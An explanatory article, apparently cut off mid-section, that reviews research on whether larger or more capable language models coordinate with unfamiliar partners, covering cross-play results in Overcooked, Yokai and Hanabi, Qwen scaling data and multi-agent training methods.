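# Does scaling language models alone produce coordination and bluffing between agents?

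## What scaling, emergence and coordination mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers increasingly run such models as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, writing code and sending messages. They also run many agents at once. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites the roughly 10,000 that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Agents in a group have to fit their actions to one another. Agents on opposite sides of a negotiation or a card game may also gain by bluffing, which means acting to mislead an opponent about one's hidden information in order to benefit from the false belief. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities develop simply because models grow larger or require specific training.

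Part of the disagreement is about words. Chirra and colleagues found that the rising general capability of language models was enough to solve coordination problems that researchers had thought would require new algorithms. A year earlier, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* that skill in groups will not "spontaneously emerge" from skill in isolation. Hu and colleagues put written questions to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, while Chirra and colleagues let leading commercial models write, test and revise programs that play cooperative games. Hu and colleagues' main comparison is between newer and older models with about the same number of parameters, so the "scaling" in their title is mostly not growth in size. Both results can be true, and neither study cleanly tests whether bigger models coordinate better.

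### Size, capability and training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most other methods in AI development as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that this simple process produces. The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

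After pretraining, developers post-train the model. They show it examples of instructions followed well and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

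Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text needs about 5 × 10²² operations. "Scale alone" means scaling with no training aimed at multi-agent behaviour. Pretraining text still contains examples of such behaviour, in poker manuals and accounts of negotiations, and a larger model may simply retain more of them.

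General capability is how well a model does across ordinary single-agent tests. It rises with scale, but also for other reasons. Hu and colleagues tested successive generations of Qwen, a family of open-weight models. At around 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on tests of mathematics, coding and academic knowledge rose from 0.23 in Qwen-1 to 0.64 in Qwen-3. That gain didn't come from more parameters, but some of it may still come from scaling, since a later generation can be trained on more text.

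People often conflate three claims about scaling and coordination. The first is that larger models coordinate better, and a fair test of it needs models that share a training recipe and differ only in scale. The second is that more capable models coordinate better. This claim relates two sets of test scores, and it can hold whether the capability came from a bigger network or a better recipe. The third is that coordination appears without targeted training, which depends on a model's training history. If a developer trained only its largest model to work in teams, larger models would coordinate better, but the ability would not have come from scale alone. A small model with excellent post-training could also coordinate better than a larger, less capable one, which would support the second claim over the first.

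### Why public models rarely isolate scale

If a company's models get better at teamwork from one release to the next, we can learn very little from this about the effect of size, because the company changed many things between releases. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines such progress as better software that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

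Kaplan's charts pair each model's pretraining loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, lists the values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
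| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points, so nearly all of the gain came after pretraining, much of it from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so 0.279 and 0.904 are not comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in the public one. Neither problem affects comparisons within each company.

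Other evidence supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was "almost entirely in post-training" and in the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for older kinds of models. In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The evaluator METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had begun to fall four to ten times faster, as 机器之心 reports, but the capability index did not speed up to match.

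Better text or a better network design lowers pretraining loss at the same compute, so even loss is not a measure of size. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public model recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of those years, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and the tests were easy, so the split at the frontier may well differ. Still, curating text can improve a model a great deal without increasing its parameters or compute, so those gains do not count as scaling.

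So if o3 coordinates better than GPT-4o, reinforcement learning is the most likely reason. Researchers can study scale more closely in open-weight model families that come in many sizes, provided the developer trained each size in the same way. Training history is harder to examine. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心, and outsiders have no list showing which of them put several agents together. This is one reason claims about coordination without targeted training are so hard to check for commercial models.

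### Coordination

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when the best action for each agent depends on what the others do. Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and each must keep to its own left or right. If both keep left, or both keep right, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they block each other and each scores 0.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
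|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both-left and both-right are each a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither robot can gain by changing its own choice alone. The difficulty is that they are equally good. If A expects B to keep left with probability q, A's average payoff is q for keeping left and 1 − q for keeping right. These are equal when q = ½, and A cannot break the tie by calculating further from the table.

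A convention breaks the tie between equally good ways to coordinate, but it works only if all parties use the same one. Agents can get a convention from prior agreement, a history of playing together, or a shared background. Shared background matters for language models because two models trained on much the same human writing may favor the same convention without having interacted.

Now suppose one team trains a pair of robots together until both always keep left, and another team, working separately, trains a pair that always keeps right. Self-play means testing an agent with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained beside. In self-play, each pair passes every time and scores a perfect 1. Cross-play means testing an agent with one that was developed independently. In cross-play, a robot from the first team and a robot from the second block each other every time and score 0, even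 though neither has got worse.

If a share p of independent training runs settles on left, two robots from different runs match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.82 when p is 0.9. With ten equally likely conventions instead of two, the expected cross-play score falls to 0.1. The self-play score is 1 in every case, so it can't be used to predict how well a robot will do with one from a different run.

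Chirra and colleagues define the two scores in the same way for longer games. J(a, b) is the expected total reward when agent a fills one role and agent b the other. If one run produces the pair a₁, b₁ and a separate run produces a₂, b₂, the first run's self-play score is J(a₁, b₁), and the cross-play score is the average of J(a₁, b₂) and J(a₂, b₁). In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a cooking game that researchers use as a coordination benchmark, agents that had trained only with their own partners averaged 145 points in self-play and −81 in cross-play. These were conventional reinforcement learning agents, not language models, and they had settled on arbitrary habits that only their training partners shared.

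Zero-shot coordination is coordination with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, with no joint training or prior agreement. Chirra and colleagues point out that high cross-play scores between separate runs of one method are necessary for it but not sufficient, because a real stranger may come from a different method. Testing a hundred copies of one language model under one prompt is self-play, though it is easy to mistake for a test with unfamiliar partners.

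Coordination differs from cooperation under conflicting interests. Suppose two agents each decide whether to share or withhold information. If both share, each scores 3, and if both withhold, each scores 1. If only one shares, the one that shares scores 0 and the other scores 5. Withholding scores higher whatever the other agent does, so predicting the other's choice perfectly would not help an agent decide, whereas in the corridor it would solve the problem. Bluffing also involves conflicting interests. The games that Chirra and colleagues used give all players one shared reward, so a player has nothing to gain from leading its partner into a mistake that lowers the score, and a high score in these games is not evidence for or against bluffing.

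Agents can agree without coordinating. Two agents that both name Paris as the capital of France have agreed, but neither took the other into account. Two copies of a model that both keep left in the corridor may be doing the same thing, and the payoffs would still reward them. The difference would show in a game where the robots arrive at a doorway wide enough for one and score 1 only if one goes and the other waits. Identical copies that see the same scene and use no randomness will make the same choice and score 0 every time. Two agents that each flip a coin would average 0.5.

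### Emergence

The idea of emergence entered the study of language models largely through *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. Steady improvement with size does not qualify. For example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Hu and colleagues describe the belief in abrupt thresholds as more contested than the belief that performance improves with scale, and some critics attribute the jumps to how researchers scored the tests. Researchers who study groups of agents also use "emergent" for patterns, such as shared norms, that arise as the agents interact. Groups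 of small models may produce these patterns too, so a new norm is not by itself evidence of emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense.

There are three competing views on how far any of this applies to coordination and bluffing. The first is that general capability produces coordination, because a model that reasons and writes code well enough can work out how to adapt to a partner. The second is that coordination needs its own training, because bargaining with others and adapting to them involve problems that don't arise when a model works alone. The third is that much of the apparent emergence comes from the prompts, the use of identical copies of a model, and the choice of score.

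## The view that general capability brings coordination with it

People who expect coordination to come with general capability point to the text that language models learn from. It contains many examples of people working together, from kitchen manuals that divide a dinner service between cooks to forum threads where card players argue over what a hint should mean. A model that predicts this text well has probably learned a good deal about how partners share work and interpret each other's actions. Planning ability should carry over too. A model that can predict how deleting a file will affect a program may also be able to predict what a partner will do when the model puts down a plate.

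Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a version of this view in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Researchers had long argued over whether a program needs a separate component to model other agents or can treat them as part of its surroundings. Brown used to be sure that it needed one, but he now thinks that smart enough models develop theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or will do, "implicitly with scale and more capable behavior broadly". His change of mind carries some weight because he had spent years on specialised systems, including superhuman poker programs and Cicero, which ranked in the top 10% of human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy and used a separate reasoning system to steer its language model.

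Brown objects that specialised methods stop working when the game changes. In two-player Texas Hold'em an opponent can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, and a poker program can consider them all. In Stratego, a board game with 40 hidden pieces, he puts the number of possibilities close to 40 factorial, or about 8 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many for the poker techniques to handle. He would rather improve general reasoning until a model can play such games well without special preparation. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) make a related point by quoting "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing compute eventually beat methods built on expert knowledge of one field. Anthropic similarly attributes whatever hacking skill its Claude Sonnet 5 has to general capabilities, since the company did not optimise the model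 for such work.

However, a "general method" can still involve a lot of training with other agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) interpreted Brown's remarks on the bitter lesson partly to mean that developers would spend large amounts of compute letting copies of a model interact and learn by trial and error. VentureBeat reports that Google researchers achieved cooperation with standard reinforcement learning, but by training against varied partners. Brown warns that self-play, which worked so well for Go, is not guaranteed to produce a sound strategy outside two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The bolder claim is that a model needs no training with other agents, because the abilities that make it good at working alone also make it good at working with partners.

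### How a frozen model learns to play with strangers

Until late 2026, most of the evidence went against the bolder claim. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Coordination*, tested language models in four cooperative games and on 198 multiple-choice questions. The models did well when the best move depended mostly on the state of the game, and struggled when they had to consider what a partner believed or intended. In 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that models of the GPT-5.2 generation coordinated poorly even in simple tasks.

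Chirra and colleagues returned to the question with newer models and a different procedure. They put each model in an ordinary commercial scaffold, the prompts, memory, tools and message rules that let a model act as an agent. They used Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The model writes a policy, a program that chooses each move from what one player has seen so far. The finished program then plays the game without further calls to the model.

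Each run starts in a fresh workspace with a description of the rules, the scoring, and what each player can see and do. The model has no internet access through its tools and cannot read the simulator's source code. It writes a policy, runs it in self-play, reads the scores and revises the code. For each revision, it logs a hypothesis and a reason for keeping or dropping the change. The model's parameters stay frozen, so everything it learns about the game goes into its notes and code. Within two hours, it submits the policy it judges most likely to do well with unfamiliar players.

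The model has to guess how its partners will play, because it has no access to the policies it will be tested with. Chirra and colleagues carried out six separate runs for each model and game, and no run could see another's work. They also worded the instructions differently in each run, since identical prompts might have produced matching habits. Then they paired policies from different runs in all 30 ordered combinations and had each pair play 1,024 games.

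Chirra and colleagues gave the models a lot of guidance in their instructions. They told every model that its policy would play with independently written partners, that the self-play score was not the target, and that it should avoid "relying on a private convention".

### Results in three games

In Overcooked V2, two cooks earn 20 points for each correct dish and lose 20 for each wrong one. Often only one of them can see the recipe. In the "grounded" layouts, a cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both but deducts 5 points. In the "demonstration" layouts, the informed cook can start the dish where the other can see the ingredients. In the "test-time" layouts, neither is possible, so the cooks have to establish a signal during the game and use the results of their deliveries to check that they understood each other.

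The table gives average cross-play scores between separate runs. The trained column gives the best score among six reinforcement learning methods on each layout.

| Layout | Best trained method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
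| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In the simple test-time layout, where conventional agents had dropped to −81, Fable's policies fell only from 174 in self-play to 172 in cross-play. In the wide test-time layout, Astra's policies fell further, from 214 to 177, as did those of Claude Opus 5, a somewhat older model, from 209 to 120.

The code shows how some of the policies did this. In one of Astra's policies, the informed cook puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient its partner then adds to the pot. It reuses markers that led to the right ingredient and tries a different one if the partner does nothing. If the marker changes halfway through a dish, the other cook treats the change as a correction and can set the unwanted dish aside. A Fable policy weighs 17 explanations of what its partner's position and direction might mean, and updates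 them around each delivery. Fable also wrote stand-in partners with different habits, some working at half speed, to test its policy. The models wrote all the code in advance, but some of these policies settle on a convention during the game, which the earlier training methods could not do.

In Yokai, players share a set of face-down cards and must move them until each colour forms a connected group. They can look at cards privately and leave limited hints. In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, Fable's policies averaged 6.9 in cross-play and Astra's averaged 6.5, compared with 5.7 for pairs of humans and 0.3 for the best trained method. When Chirra and colleagues gave the players perfect memory, Astra scored 7.3 and Fable 7.0, compared with 4.8 for the best trained method. With sixteen cards, both models scored 8.0, while the trained method scored zero even with its own partner.

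The human figure comes from only 25 games and has a standard error of 0.5. Fable's lead over it is a little over twice the combined standard error, and Astra's is about one and a half times. Fable's policies probably did better than the human players, and Astra's may have. Neither model's policies played with a human.

The coding agents did less well at Hanabi. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the group uses a limited number of hints to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Chirra and colleagues again paired policies from separate runs with each other, and also with two kinds of outside partner. Researchers had trained the AH2AC2 bots on records of human games, and hobbyists had written the Will-Hanabi bot to follow the H-group conventions, a published system that many human players use.

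| Method | Cross-play between runs | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy self-play | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid guided by Astra's code | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy self-play adds randomness during training to discourage arbitrary habits, and off-belief learning restricts what an agent may infer from a partner's past moves. Both methods outscored Fable by more than 4 points when agents from separate runs of the same method played together. Chirra and colleagues suspect that code for tracking beliefs over a long history of hints is hard to write, whereas a neural network can learn to track them over billions of moves. But the trained agents could hardly play with the Will-Hanabi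 bot. Fable, given a description of the conventions, scored close to the 21.05 points that the bot gets with a copy of itself.

For the hybrid, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network in self-play while penalising it for departing from the code policy's moves. Its training loss was the ordinary self-play loss plus 0.2 times the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the code's move. The hybrid had the best scores with both outside partners and nearly closed the gap between runs. This weakens the bolder claim, because the best all-round Hanabi player needed both a general model's knowledge of human conventions and a large amount of training in the game itself.

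### Stronger models, and what they aim for

Chirra and colleagues ran the same test on weaker models. The table gives cross-play scores for seven of them, ordered from worst to best by average rank across eleven game settings.

| Model | Overcooked, test-time simple | Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | Hanabi, no conventions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
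| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 155 | 4.7 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 168 | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 155 | 7.3 | 19.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 172 | 7.0 | 19.5 |

The best evidence for this view is that the same procedure nearly fails with one model and gets record scores with another, and that models that do well in one game mostly do well in the others.

A weak model might fail simply because it writes poor programs, so Chirra and colleagues repeated the Overcooked experiment but told the models to maximise only the self-play score. Models that ranked higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general benchmarks, again scored higher in self-play, but the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores was also larger. When only self-play counted, the more capable models were better at finding conventions that an unfamiliar partner could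 not follow.

Capability therefore made the models better at whichever goal they had, but not more inclined to play in a way that outsiders could follow. Part of the wider gap could come from stricter selection when self-play was the goal. In that case, Chirra and colleagues re-tested the candidates and selected the highest scorer themselves, but when cross-play was the goal, they let the model choose.

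Yokai results also follow general capability only roughly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on an earlier version of the same index: 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.2 for Astra, 63.1 for Opus 5 and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. Sol and Astra are almost level on the index, yet Astra scored 7.3 in nine-card Yokai and Sol scored 4.7. Opus 5 did much worse than Astra in Yokai despite its higher index score. Something besides the ability that the index measures probably affects Yokai scores, although Chirra and colleagues used a later version of the index, which may order these models differently.

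### Feedback, memory and new kitchens

Chirra and colleagues compared three ways of producing a policy to see how much the scaffold and the feedback contributed. In single-shot generation, a model received all the information in one prompt and wrote one program. In the first-attempt condition, the model could use the scaffold's tools but submitted its program before seeing any test results. In the full procedure, it revised the program using feedback. They tested three models in ten game settings, which makes 30 comparisons.

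Revision raised the average cross-play score above the first attempt's in all 30 cases and above single-shot generation's in 25. The tools alone helped little, since the first attempt beat single-shot generation in only eight cases. Some gains were large, such as Sol's rise in the simple test-time kitchen from 69 with single-shot generation to 155 after revision.

The choice of model still mattered more than revision in most settings. Astra's single-shot policies beat Sol's revised ones in seven of the ten settings, although some margins were small, and beat the best trained method in nine. The strongest models did not do better by testing more. Fable averaged about 8 official evaluations per run, while Sol averaged about 25. Revision may not help a weak enough model at all. Luna's cross-play score in sixteen-card Yokai stayed below 0.1. Brown makes a similar point about reasoning in general,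 that extra thinking helps only once a model has a certain level of ability.

Another explanation is that the models had read about these games. Chirra and colleagues asked four of them to name the six Overcooked V2 layouts, explain the coordination problem in each and draw the floor plans. Astra named none of the layouts and scored zero on explaining the coordination problems, yet its policies beat every trained method. The two Claude models named all six, but no model redrew a layout exactly. These answers make it unlikely that Astra reproduced a memorized solution. They are weaker evidence that it hadn't learned from text about similar games, because a model can do that and still be unable to name the benchmark.

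In Hanabi, the models already knew some of the H-group conventions. They earned between 83% and 89% of the available points when asked to recall the conventions, and between 42% and 75% on worked examples. Fable scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot without being given a description of the conventions, but it could have remembered many of them from its training text. People who think that models learn to cooperate from human writing would expect this. The score is therefore not evidence that Fable worked out a stranger's habits from scratch.

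Chirra and colleagues also designed two new kitchens, which the models could not have read about. In cross-play, Astra scored 66 in one and 77 in the other, and Fable scored 64 and 75. Agents trained by conventional self-play scored 31 and 36, although with their own partners they scored 90 and 80, matching or beating the coding agents. The new kitchens pose more open-ended problems than the original six, which each test one skill. They keep the game's general rules, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer to new layouts than to new kinds of cooperation.

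### How far the result supports scale alone

Chirra and colleagues seem right that general capability was enough for coordination in the games they tested, apart from the shortfall in Hanabi. But their results do not establish that models learn to coordinate simply by becoming larger.

The models were told what to aim for, so they didn't have to notice that their partners might be strangers or decide that private conventions were a bad idea. Their partners were written from the same instructions, so in Overcooked and Yokai every policy played with another that was also designed to be adaptable. When Chirra and colleagues paired policies from different models, the scores stayed above those of the best trained method in every Overcooked and Yokai setting they tested, with Astra and Fable the strongest pair. But those policies also came from the same instructions. Only the Hanabi bots had not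 been prepared in this way.

Post-training may also have contributed to the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" for Fable 5.1, and reinforcement learning on code is likely to help with a test that consists of writing code. Some developers also train models for teamwork. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* explains that Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 to break a task into parts and give them to sub-agents. When Chirra and colleagues tested a later model in that family, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it scored 95 in the simple test-time kitchen, well below Astra and Fable, so this kind of training evidently doesn't guarantee a top score. Delegating work to sub-agents is also a different skill from adapting to a stranger. Still, the leading models may have practised with other agents in training.

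These results bear least on the claim about size, because Chirra and colleagues ordered the models by capability, not by number of parameters. Running the same procedure on different sizes of one open-weight family would be a cleaner test. It need not be expensive, since the main experiments ran on subscriptions of about $200 a month and the code is public. The main obstacle is that small models might all score close to zero, as Luna did in sixteen-card Yokai, which would hide any effect of size.

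Finally, writing a policy in advance is an unusual way to coordinate. The model has up to two hours to think about possible partners, can simulate some of them and need not react to anyone in real time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents software features that could conflict and let them exchange messages as they worked. The pairs did worse than a single agent that built both features. The study used earlier models, so newer ones may well do better, but a model that can write a cooperative program will not necessarily work well with another agent on a shared task.

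### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Supporters of the general-capability view can also point to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which describes how a very large team of the company's agents proved that a smooth fluid at rest, under a smooth force, can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents evidently did far more thinking and writing than talking to each other.

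OpenAI's staff also did some of the coordinating. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and encouraged them to try different approaches. After roughly 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others, including the group that succeeded. Quanta Magazine likewise describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

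The model was also exceptional. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and put the cost of the proof in the millions of dollars. OpenAI was still training the model and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. So the model, the number of agents, the compute and the human guidance either changed together or were never varied.

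A large group of agents can succeed with very little coordination. Suppose each agent, working alone, has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The Navier–Stokes agents did exchange messages and build on intermediate results, so they probably gained something from working together. Measuring that gain would require a comparison run with the same number of tokens but no communication between agents, and OpenAI reports no such run.

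Anthropic has published smaller tests with better comparisons. In one, it had Fable 5.1 rebuild 166 programs from their compiled versions, either as a single agent or as a team of five that could send messages and share code. The team reached a score of 0.6 in half the time but used more tokens. Because the model was the same in both cases, the test measures the benefit of working as a team. In another, Anthropic had swarms of agents build a text-based game and varied the model generation, the number of agents and the prompt, which can begin to separate the effects that the Navier–Stokes run mixed together.

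## The view that coordination needs its own training

The opposing view starts from the fact that partners differ. Suppose an agent is buying a used van for a client. A low first offer may work on a seller who needs the money this week but annoy one who has thirty other buyers. Whether the offer is right depends on the seller, which makes it hard to train a model to make the right one. Hu and colleagues argue that the usual training methods need a stable reward, and so rely on each task having one correct answer or one preferred way of doing it. In a group, the quality of an action depends on the partners' goals and beliefs, which can change during the interaction. They add that bargaining, competition and norms raise problems that do not arise when a model works alone, so they see no theoretical reason to expect practice alone to teach a model to solve them.

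This is a reason for doubt but not a proof. A model can learn from text that sellers differ, then work out from a seller's replies which kind it is dealing with. A developer can also reward the final result, such as the price paid, without deciding in advance what the best offer is. Rewarding the result would still be training with other agents, which is what Hu and colleagues want, while learning about sellers from text would not.

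Hu and colleagues divide what a model needs in a group into four abilities:

- Understanding covers other agents' beliefs, intentions and emotions, and the norms and conventions they share.
- Planning means choosing one's own steps while allowing for what others will do, often with limited information and messages that arrive late.
- Communication has to be efficient. Reasoning models tend to write at length where a person would use a few words, and Hu and colleagues suggest that agents may need compressed or code-like messages.
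- Adaptation means revising beliefs and plans when a partner does something unexpected. An agent could have the other three abilities and still fail here, because plans break down.

They offer the list as a preliminary blueprint, and their experiments cover only understanding and planning.

### Results from 41 models

The experiments used 41 instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Meta LLaMA families. The models were released between 2023 and 2025 and had from 0.5 billion to 235 billion parameters. Four benchmarks tested work done alone, in mathematics, coding, academic knowledge and graduate-level science. Two tested understanding, one with 2,860 questions on theory of mind and the other with 400 on emotions. The seventh tested planning with the 198 questions from *LLM-Coordination*.

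Among Qwen models of around 8 billion parameters, single-agent test scores rose from 0.23 to 0.64, while understanding rose only from 0.44 to 0.55. Planning stayed largely flat, between about 0.2 and 0.35, and the LLaMA models of that size showed the same pattern. For Qwen models of just under 2 billion parameters, single-agent accuracy roughly tripled and planning accuracy rose by about 30%.

Those comparisons are between generations, but Hu and colleagues' appendix lists every model's scores, so model sizes can be compared within one generation. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5.

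| Parameters | Single-agent tests | Understanding | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 3 billion | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 billion | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 14 billion | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 32 billion | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 72 billion | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The planning score doubled from the smallest model to the largest. From 7 billion parameters upwards it rose by 19 points, while single-agent accuracy rose by only about half as much, the reverse of the pattern across generations. If Alibaba trained the seven sizes in much the same way, this is the closest the study comes to a test of scale. The gain in planning seems to stop at around 32 billion parameters.

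Larger models also improved between generations. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter models rose from 0.39 in the first generation to 0.52 in Qwen2.5, and LLaMA's 70-billion-parameter models rose from 0.33 in LLaMA-2 to 0.50 in LLaMA-3.3, with a dip to 0.41 in between. Hu and colleagues describe models of this size as showing little or no upward trend, which is hard to reconcile with their figures.

Even the flat line near 8 billion parameters is uncertain. With 198 questions, a score of 30% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 198), or about 6 points either way. The Qwen models' scores rose from 0.28 to 0.35. The margin for a difference between two such scores is about 9 points, so the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of 16 points, though the range is probably somewhat narrower because the models answered the same questions. The choice of model also matters.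 Qwen3-8B scored 0.35, while the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.47. Such a large lead for the smaller model is odd, and the cause may be something like the way each model formats its answers.

Grouping the single-agent tests together is also a problem, because progress on them was uneven. Near 8 billion parameters, Qwen's mathematics score rose from 0.12 to 0.81, but its graduate-level science score rose only from 0.28 to 0.36, barely more than the gain in planning. So slow progress is not limited to multi-agent tests. Scores rose fastest in mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. This fits the idea that abilities improve where training aims at them, but gives less support to the idea that group abilities are of a different kind.

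The best support for Hu and colleagues comes from the joint planning questions in the planning test, which also covers comprehension of the game and theory of mind. The highest joint planning score was 36%, from Qwen2-72B. Qwen3-235B got 33%, even though it scored 0.80 on the single-agent tests to Qwen2-72B's 0.64. The best comprehension score was 82%, so models could often follow the game without finding the move that suited their partner. Each part uses only some of the 198 questions, so its margins of error are wider, but models seem to have improved little at joint planning despite a year or more of progress on other tests.

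The test does not fit the argument very well, though. Hu and colleagues argue that the right action depends on the partner, but each question has one correct answer and no partner to reply. A model could score well by reasoning carefully about a written puzzle, and a model that adapts well over several rounds could not show it. They say the field needs interactive tests, which take far more resources because measuring each success rate requires many repeated games. The newest models they tested are also from 2025, and Chirra and colleagues' stronger results come from models released a year later.

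Across all 41 models, planning accuracy tends to rise with single-agent accuracy, but the fitted curve flattens, and models with similar single-agent scores can differ widely in planning. Single-agent ability was therefore an unreliable guide to performance on these planning questions, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes.

### What happens when researchers train for teamwork

A more direct approach is to train models for coordination and see what changes. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) does this with small Qwen3 models. In the first task, four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model each receive a private number from 1 to 99, written in words. The agents can message one another, and the team succeeds if any of them submits all four numbers in ascending order. Sorting the numbers is easy, but the agents also have to send their own number, read the others, keep track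 of who sent what, and wait until everyone has reported.

A team earns 0 if it fails. If it succeeds, it earns 1 minus a quarter of the share of its token allowance that it used, so a successful team that uses half its allowance earns 0.875. Eight teams attempt each problem. Training then weights every token a team's members wrote, including messages, by (R − mean) ÷ standard deviation, where R is the team's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight teams' rewards. This reinforces what teams with above-average rewards did and discourages what teams with below-average rewards did. The method does not assign credit to individual members.

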